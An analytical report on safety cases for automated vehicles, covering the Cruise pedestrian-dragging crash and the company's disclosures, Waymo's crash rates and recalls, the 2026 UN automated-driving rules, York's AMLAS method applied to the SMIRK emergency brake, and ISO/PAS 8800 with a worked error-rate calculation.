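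The design assumed that stopping at the kerb is safer than stopping in the road. That is reasonable for most collisions, but it depends on the car correctly identifying what it has hit, and a careful assessor should have asked for evidence that it could. Injury statistics would not have exposed the problem, because Cruise's driverless cars had covered only about five million miles, and its recall notice estimated that a crash like this, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once in every 10 to 100 million. An indicator that counted premature movement after minor bumps would have been more likely to reveal it.

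### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise's response team first rated the crash a minor collision. At 3:45 the next morning, an internal message stated that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew this by the time the company briefed officials later that day.

City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that Cruise did not tell it about the dragging, which Quinn Emanuel partly blames in its report on a poor internet connection during the meeting. Cruise apparently sent the full video to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but did not raise the dragging in their meeting and left it out of the written reports filed one day and ten days after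 the crash.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut its workforce by 24%. It also paid the woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. A month later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

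This matters for all safety cases, because almost all the evidence in them comes from the developer. A regulator who never learns of an event cannot use an indicator to refute a claim in the safety case. California has since tightened its rules. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces standards for remote operations staff and wider data reporting.

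### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a far longer driverless record than Cruise had. It reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026 and publishes its crash rates beside a human benchmark. Its method passed peer review in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently in a 2025 paper by Waymo researchers covering 56.7 million miles. The newer figures are the company's own update.

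*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, adds an independent check. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways.

| Source and miles | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
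| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million | With non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo, 220.6 million | With any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Waymo, 220.6 million | With serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.06 (0.01–0.17) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are approximate. They are based on a Poisson distribution for the crash counts inferred from Waymo's percentages (roughly 156 and 3), and they do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

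The human rate is the weakest part of the comparison. Human drivers leave more than half of all crashes unreported, whereas Waymo had to report almost any contact until June 2025, when NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for police reports. To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues read the description of every incident and judged that 78%, across all companies, were too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. Waymo instead raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported, and it weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

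These choices make a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, a figure that covers the wider urban area and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.70 is 90% below its benchmark. It would be 45% below the lower figure, but that comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that no driver would have reported. Waymo therefore does seem to have a lower injury crash rate, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark, and the narrow intervals don't reflect this.

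Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, too wide to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people at avoiding them. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was slightly above the human one, but that comparison also rests on few crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries regardless of how well the cars drive. The record is still too short to judge deaths alone, since even 220.6 million miles without a death would be fewer than the 275 million that the failure-free-miles formula requires.

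Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint that covers every company reporting to NHTSA. Collisions with an oncoming car during a turn and single-vehicle crashes both make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another car, while human drivers show an even split. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and it agreed with NHTSA's structured data on the crash type only 74% of the time, though the rear-end result rests on the structured data itself. The different mix seems to favour driverless cars, but it also means that the human ratio of deaths to minor crashes can't be applied to them.

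### Recalls without crashes

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin had listed 19 cases, one with a pupil still in the road, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five violations came after the software update that was supposed to fix the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether that update was adequate. In the spring of 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

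Motorway roadworks have caused the most trouble. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes a June recall of 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which cars entered closed sections. Waymo had taken its cars off motorways, but they were back by the autumn, and eight more drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the ODD on 6 November, and three more incidents followed three days later, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall papers in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these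 last eleven incidents.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns the closed lanes. The other follows a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car stopped at the officer's signal, but the software did not retain the instruction once passing vehicles hid the officer from view, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Uber's and Cruise's software had also lost information about people it had already detected. Uber's erased a pedestrian's history, and Cruise's lost track of a woman whom another car had just struck.

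NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

The claim that Waymo's cars stop for school buses proved false, as did the later claim that an update had fixed the fault. In Waymo's defence, people pass school buses too, and a recall doesn't measure how often they do. The recalls also would not have disproved a safety case that claimed only "fewer serious injuries than human drivers". But every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a fault of this kind could occur at any school bus in any city. It makes sense for a regulator to act on it before it shows up in the injury figures, though it is less encouraging that a school district had to do some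 of the counting.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument against safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She reasoned that engineers asked to argue that their system is safe will find arguments that it is, because people look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest (confirmation bias). She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could do harm. She also pointed out that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

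The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about thirty years. The safety case had failed to deal with the danger of fuel reaching a hot-air pipe, the likely cause of the fire.

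According to Koopman, some Cruise staff talked in much the same way after the San Francisco crash, calling the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Engineers who see a scenario that way will not put much effort into arguing that their car can handle it.

UL 4600 includes independent review, which defenders of safety cases usually cite as a safeguard. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Besides formal independence, a reviewer needs the time and competence to disagree, and something to gain from finding a mistake.

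A better answer is to make the search for mistakes part of the case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and eliminate them. Take claim 1.2, that the car stays put until it has located everybody nearby. A recording of a car moving off too soon would rebut the claim directly. Finding that the test dummies were easier to detect than people would undermine the evidence. If every test used a person lying fully under the car, that would undercut the inference from the evidence to the claim, because even accurate results would not show that the car can detect someone whose legs stick out at the side. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, from 2020, goes further and has developers record in the case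 the defeaters they have considered, so that a reviewer can see what doubts they had and why they considered them resolved.

This meets much of Leveson's point, since it gives engineers the hostile question she wants them to ask. It does not remove the bias, because somebody who regards a scenario as insane can still write it down as a defeater and dismiss it in one line. Her preferred approach, hazard analysis, has the same weakness, because the people who do it also decide which hazards are worth pursuing. At least a written case lets an outsider see where the engineers gave up. Performance indicators also help, because once a developer has fixed a threshold and somebody else can see the count, the result no longer depends on what the engineers believe. There has been less progress on Leveson's complaint about empirical evidence. Nobody has run a convincing comparison of accident rates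 with and without safety cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### The UN rules of June 2026

UL 4600 is voluntary, but the safety case for driverless cars became part of international vehicle law on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems. The UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for full automation.

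The rules require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, a standing organisation that assigns responsibility for safety, looks for hazards and learns from incidents throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and show that its simulations are credible. Once the cars are in use, it must monitor them and report on their performance, and the cars must record safety-related data. According to the notes of the forum's March session, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. In that respect they resemble UL 4600.

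Unlike UL 4600, the UN rules set a level of performance, requiring the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the human benchmark in the Waymo studies, which includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. Teoh and colleagues say that they measured how people drive, not how well a person could drive. Waymo's low crash rates therefore do not by themselves show that its cars meet the UN standard.

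The phrase is also less definite than it sounds. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, gives numerical guidance, with a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In the Cruise car, that driver would have hit the woman before braking if the clock started when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car's first collision would then be excusable. If the clock started when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before impact, the model driver would have begun to brake with 1.75 seconds left and stopped well short. Whether the collision was excusable therefore depends on what a careful driver ought to notice, which a reaction time can't determine. There is no such doubt about the pullover. Even according to the analysis that Cruise commissioned, an attentive driver would not have driven on without checking.

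The forum adopted the rules as two instruments because countries approve cars in two ways. The UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the draft, comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan. A government that applies the Regulation has an authority approve each type of vehicle before sale, and the other governments that apply it must in principle accept the approval. The Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China also belong. It has similar content, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises, but it doesn't require governments to accept each other's approvals. A country that votes for it must put it through its own rule-making process, but can still reject it at the end. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars,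 it has no force until NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

The Regulation does not bind anyone immediately either. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new Regulation, so early 2027 is more likely. National versions will also differ. China told a preparatory meeting that its regulation would build on the global text and add more detailed provisions. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals.

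Reactions to the UN rules were mostly positive. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects them to spare developers from differing national requirements. The FIA, the international motoring federation, was more guarded. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* warns against treating the rules as definitive validation of the technology.

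The more serious worry is who will judge the safety cases. With few fixed tests, the reliability of an approval depends on the authority that reads the argument, and under mutual recognition other countries accept the approval even if that authority read carelessly. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A manufacturer can therefore look for a lenient authority, and the countries that accept its approval need not have anyone able to spot the problem.

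According to a May 2026 document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters still planned to review the mutual recognition provisions, decide how large a software update can be before it needs fresh scrutiny, and work out how in-service monitoring will operate in practice.

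## York's AMLAS method and the SMIRK emergency brake

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole car but leaves the developer to work out the argument for each learned component. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides an outline of that argument and the steps for collecting evidence. A Swedish project applied the method from start to finish to SMIRK, an emergency brake that runs in a simulator. The project published the safety case, software and test results, so anyone can check the argument against the results.

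### The programme at York

AMLAS came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, funded by the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports safety research. In 2016 a review for the Foundation named assurance and regulation as the biggest obstacle to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems, according to the programme's *Safe, assured and regulated robotics and autonomous systems*. The programme opened in 2018 with £12 million, directed by John McDermid, a York professor of software safety. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in May 2024 as a £10 million partnership between the same funders, again with McDermid as director. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* puts the Foundation's grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, so the university presumably provides much of the rest.

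York works with companies and regulators as well as doing research. *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, reports 26 demonstrator projects since 2018, in fields including shipping, space and healthcare. McDermid joined the UK Department for Transport's College of Experts in 2024, and the Centre is preparing guidance on autonomous ships with DNV, a Norwegian assurance company.

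### The six stages of AMLAS

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide assurance into six stages. In each stage, developers produce evidence and use it to fill in a safety argument pattern, a ready-made outline of claims with blanks for the details of the system. York's patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard form of diagram in which each claim branches into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly.

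| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assurance scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements that the component must meet | The component meets them in its stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the originals, and the model meets them |
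| 3. Data management | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; validation results | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design choices; internal test results | The developers chose and trained the model suitably |
| 5. Model verification | The model; the measurable requirements; data the developers have not seen | Verification results and a log of how testers got them | The model meets each requirement on new inputs |
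| 6. Model deployment | The model; system requirements and descriptions; operational scenarios | Integration test results; a log of expected errors | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in use |

Stage 1 takes the system's hazard analysis as given, which is an explicit assumption in the argument. A developer who overlooks a hazard can therefore complete all six stages without finding it.

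The second stage turns a goal such as "identify pedestrians" into requirements an engineer can measure, the step that Salay and colleagues found so difficult. In York's example, a component must identify people at a crossing "in their correct position". The box the model draws around each person may therefore be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Developers must set requirements for performance and for robustness, which is how well the model copes with variations such as poor light or a failing sensor.

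The data must then be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For a road-sign detector, Hawkins and colleagues combine 43 signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. They accept that most data sets will have gaps, and ask developers to identify and justify them. Their example of poor balance is a kidney-failure prediction model trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male.

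Developers use the internal test data to choose between models, but they must never see the verification data. If they knew which images a model had failed on, they could train it to pass those images without correcting the general weakness. The people who collect verification data should also look for realistic ways to make the model fail, which requires a different attitude from building one.

In the last stage, engineers design the rest of the system to tolerate the model's mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images, in a car that uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But a pedestrian who is hard to recognise in one image is usually hard to recognise in the next, as SMIRK's results confirm.

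### SMIRK's road, detector and anomaly check

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, believe theirs is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They work at Lund University, several engineering companies and the Swedish research institute RISE. They used ISO 21448 (then a draft) for the whole system and AMLAS for the learned component, and found that the two fit together well.

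SMIRK assists a driver on country roads and can only brake. Its ODD is deliberately very narrow. The road has a single lane with clear markings and open fields on either side, the sun is overhead, and the car travels at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When it calculates that a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a freely available object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range in most of SMIRK's requirements. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles its training data, and simple rules reject physically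 impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It does this well for images like those in its training data and badly for others, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK ignores any object for which the difference exceeds a threshold. The check worked poorly at close range, so SMIRK does not apply it to objects less than 10 metres away.

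All the images came from Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator whose catalogue offered eight suitable human figures. Borg and colleagues used two men and a woman for development, two other figures for internal tests and the remaining three for verification. They also divided up five plain shapes, which represented all objects other than pedestrians. The detector's training examples without a pedestrian showed either an empty road or a cylinder.

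### From a hazard to a test result

At a workshop, the project's engineers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they called ghost braking. A driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. This second hazard can be traced through every stage.

The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Ghost braking violates the "only if" half, so the engineers required the learned component to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, and set a limit of 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. This led to a data requirement that the objects used as counterexamples be of types that may appear in the ODD. The engineers met it with the five shapes, because the simulator's road contained only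 what they put on it.

During training, SMIRK's developers set the detector's confidence threshold to produce 0.1% false positives on the development data. The detector produced 0.42% on the internal test data, mostly because it mistook cones and spheres for people. Even this figure makes the detector look better than it is, because about 97% of the test images contain a pedestrian. The detector raised a false alarm in at least one in ten of the images without one.

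Engineers from Infotiv, which had not helped develop the model, then tested it on the verification data. The detector alone failed again, at 0.21%, but with the autoencoder the figure was 0.015%, well within the limit. The autoencoder rejected every shape. In the 23 remaining errors, the detector had found a pedestrian but drawn a badly fitting box, so they were not cases of ghost braking. Finally, in 13 simulated encounters with a shape in the car's path, the complete system never braked.

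A test exposed a weakness, the design already included a measure against it, and a reader can trace each step, which is how AMLAS should work. However, the measure made the other hazard worse.

### Whom the check rejected

The autoencoder sometimes rejects people too. Within 80 metres, it reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. The table gives the results on the verification data.

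| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written; 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

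SMIRK also met its remaining performance requirements, on position and processing speed. The largest position error was 12.8 cm against a limit of 50 cm, and it never took more than 52 milliseconds to process an image, against a limit of 100.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The specification allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the limits must be a mistake, and neither the internal reviewers nor the independent testers seem to have corrected it.

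A more serious problem is that SMIRK exceeded the 7% limit on misses for one type of pedestrian. The three figures in the verification data were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The autoencoder caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Each figure appears in roughly 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of his images. The average does not show this because SMIRK missed the other two much less often.

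This is probably because the construction worker looked least like the three people in the training data. An autoencoder measures only unfamiliarity, so an unfamiliar person can score as badly as a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues singled out children as the most difficult group and showed that this group passed, but they did not discuss the worker, who is one of the pedestrians a driver is most likely to meet standing in a country road. To their credit, they published the figures that expose the problem, which few companies would do.

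The misses also cluster. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians per image. If those misses were independent, two or more would occur in about 0.4% of five-image sequences, but the actual figure was six times higher. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. This rule makes sense for a cone, but if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian before braking starts, SMIRK will not brake and the driver has to.

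### Two collisions that passed

For the final tests, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, and the car's speed. From the 2,430 combinations, they selected 25 that together include every pair of values. They ran each one as specified and again with its numbers randomly changed by up to 10%.

SMIRK started to brake in all 25 of the original scenarios as soon as the radar indicated an imminent collision, and it avoided the pedestrian in 23 of them. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. In the other, the pedestrian was 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before impact.

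Distance alone does not easily explain either result. Braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 11 m/s stops in under 8 metres. Even with the pedestrian running towards it at 3 m/s, the faster car should have slowed to about 3.4 m/s before contact. The learned component responded immediately, so the delay probably arose in the radar or the brakes. Borg and colleagues do not explain the delay.

Both tests still counted as passes, because SMIRK only had to start braking, not avoid a collision. That is a fair test of the pedestrian detector, which is all that AMLAS covers. But the verdicts alone don't show that the car hit somebody at almost full speed, and whoever wrote the safety case for the whole car would have to deal with that.

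The number of tests is also small. By the failure-free formula used earlier for road miles, 50 runs without a failure to brake would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters. This bound assumes the runs are a random sample of the encounters a driver would have, but the project chose them for variety.

### What the safety case leaves open

The argument shows that the detector usually recognises simulated people it has not seen before, on one simulated road, and that the autoencoder rejects simple shapes. This result is useful, and within the ODD most of the evidence supports it. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

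The simulator is part of the difficulty. Its background hardly varies apart from drifting clouds, so the tests provide little evidence of how often SMIRK would brake for a mailbox or a deer. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the shapes share another, simpler one. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, but think the data and deployment stages would change the most.

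The ODD excludes most of the situations that have caused trouble elsewhere. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle at night, and the woman in San Francisco was lying under the car. SMIRK's safety case covers neither situation, because it applies only in daylight and to an upright pedestrian with nothing else on the road. Even for such a small domain, AMLAS requires 34 separate documents, data sets and other items, and the published case is more than 70 pages long. Each new condition would require more data and tests, both for the condition itself and for its combinations with the existing ones.

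People still have to judge whether the data are sufficient. The main evidence for SMIRK's data requirements is a formal inspection in which reviewers read the specification separately, compared their findings and checked the corrections. That is a good way to find omissions, but the reviewers all came from the project's own organisations. They also had to make choices that no calculation could settle. For example, the proportions of men, women and children roughly match those in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, except that the project increased the share of women for fairness.

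The numerical limits have even less justification. The 93% target comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, and the project confirmed that SMIRK could reach it. Nobody worked out how many people a car would hit if its detector were right 93% of the time. Under AMLAS, the target for acceptable risk should come from the system's hazard analysis, but the guidance has no formula for converting that target into an error rate per image. The conversion would depend on how often pedestrians step out, how errors cluster and how often the driver brakes in time. York's researchers were still working on this part of the problem in 2025. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) surveys the ways of writing such requirements and warns that traditional approaches may not suit machine learning.

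### AMLAS in other industries

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method again, using the example of a road-sign detector. The detector can be dangerous even when it reads a sign correctly. If it places a stop sign from a motorway exit on the main carriageway, the car may halt in fast traffic. They report that developers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, and that it has supported guidance for defence, healthcare and cars. They focus mainly on conventional models such as image classifiers, rather than generative ones such as large language models.

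Craft Prospect, a space company, tried AMLAS on a simulated satellite mission to monitor wildfires, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists driving systems that have been subjects of AMLAS or similar methods, including SMIRK and a component of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts how other road users will move. These examples show that engineers outside York can follow the method, but they are not evidence that it prevents accidents. Much of the account of its success comes from its developers.

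*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on development at the expense of models that keep learning in use, and for lacking software to manage the evidence. The first criticism matters less for cars and aircraft with frozen models. On the second, York released a prototype tool in 2022 that assembles the safety case as developers work through the stages. SMIRK's main problems came from the choice of limits and from how people read the results, which neither criticism addresses. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn by trial and error instead of from labelled examples.

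York's companion method for whole systems, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the hazards and system requirements that AMLAS takes as given, so a developer can use the two together. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, sets out York's wider approach to autonomous systems. The Centre has since published a broader outline, the BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded), which also covers the social effects of an AI system, and its researchers have begun to write about frontier models. Other institutions doing comparable work include RISE in Sweden, the University of Waterloo in Canada and Fraunhofer IKS in Germany. Salay and Czarnecki studied ISO 26262 at Waterloo, and Simon Burton of Fraunhofer IKS reviewed a draft of AMLAS.

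## ISO/PAS 8800 and the safety of AI in road vehicles

SMIRK's developers had no way to derive a target for their detector's accuracy. In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a document for carmakers devoted to learned components. It doesn't supply a target, but it explains how a developer should derive and justify one.

PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a format ISO uses to publish guidance sooner than it could publish a full international standard. ISO (2021) presented the project to the UN working party on automated vehicles more than three years before publication. The 172-page text costs 227 Swiss francs, but the introduction and table of contents are free. BSI, the British standards body, has published a free worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins,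 2025), which restates many of the requirements. Richard Hawkins is also the lead author of AMLAS, and his example follows much the same steps.

### What it adds to the older standards

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is relevant whenever the AI has to meet a safety requirement, whether the AI performs the function itself or acts as a safety mechanism for something else. It would therefore cover SMIRK's autoencoder, which checks the pedestrian detector.

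Some of these systems fall outside ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to another such system, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. No complex sensors were involved, so ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were enough without ISO 21448.

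ISO lists three ways an AI element can cause unsafe behaviour. The examples in the table are for an imaginary network that reads traffic lights.

| Kind of error | Example | Standard that ISO/PAS 8800 extends |
|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network reads a red light as green because the sun is behind it | ISO 21448 |
| Systematic error | A programming mistake swaps the colours before the image reaches the network | ISO 26262 |
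| Random hardware error | A memory fault changes one of the weights | ISO 26262 |

Older methods already deal with the programming mistake and the memory fault. For output insufficiencies, ISO proposes a causal model, which developers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. In the traffic-light network, the root cause might be a shortage of training images with low sun. The network would then be poor at recognising washed-out lights, which does no harm until the triggering condition, a low sun, occurs. The network then reports green, the planning software accepts it, and the car drives into the junction. Developers can break this chain at any point, by collecting more images, shading the camera or making the planner require stronger evidence before it accepts a green light.

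Simon Burton led the work on the specification, according to AcademicJobs (*Simon Burton*). *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) had already proposed basing safety arguments on a causal model, with four categories of evidence. The specification has sections on both.

As Hawkins restates the rules, every detailed requirement on the AI must trace either to something outside the AI, such as a requirement from the vehicle's safety analysis, or to a root cause or triggering condition. A triggering condition such as low sun can therefore have its own requirement, which a single accuracy figure for all conditions would not provide.

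### From a red light to an error rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car relies on a learned classifier to read traffic lights, and the hazard is that it enters a junction on red. The developer accepts at most one injury crash from this cause in 100 million miles. If one entry on red in ten injures somebody, the car can run a red light at most once in 10 million miles. If it meets one red light per mile, it can miss at most one in 10 million.

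ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which ISO leaves to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards for the whole vehicle. The AI developer starts with the results of that analysis.

Suppose the classifier misses a red light in 1% of camera frames. The car stops if the classifier sees red in any of the last five frames before it is too late to brake, so it runs the light only if the classifier misses all five. If the misses were independent, the chance of that would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, a thousand times lower than the target.

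But the failures are not independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records five in a sixth of a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves just over two metres in that time. If the sun is behind the light in the first frame, it will still be there in the fifth. Suppose this happens in one approach in 1,000, and the classifier then misses 90% of frames.

| Conditions | Share of approaches | Frames missed | Approaches with all five frames missed |
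|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind the light | 0.1% | 90% | 59% |
| All others | 99.9% | 0.91% | About 6 in 100 billion |
| Together | 100% | 1% | 0.059%, or one in 1,700 |

The classifier still misses 1% of frames overall, but the car now runs one red light in 1,700, almost 6,000 times the permitted rate. The calculation behind the last column is

P = Σ p_c m_c⁵

where p_c is the share of approaches under condition c and m_c is the miss rate per frame under that condition. The fifth power makes the easy approaches almost irrelevant, so nearly all the risk comes from the glare. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the five frames as independent once the sun is in place. If the same 1% of approaches failed in every frame, the car would run one red light in 100. A miss rate of 1% per frame is therefore compatible with results that differ by a factor of 100 million.

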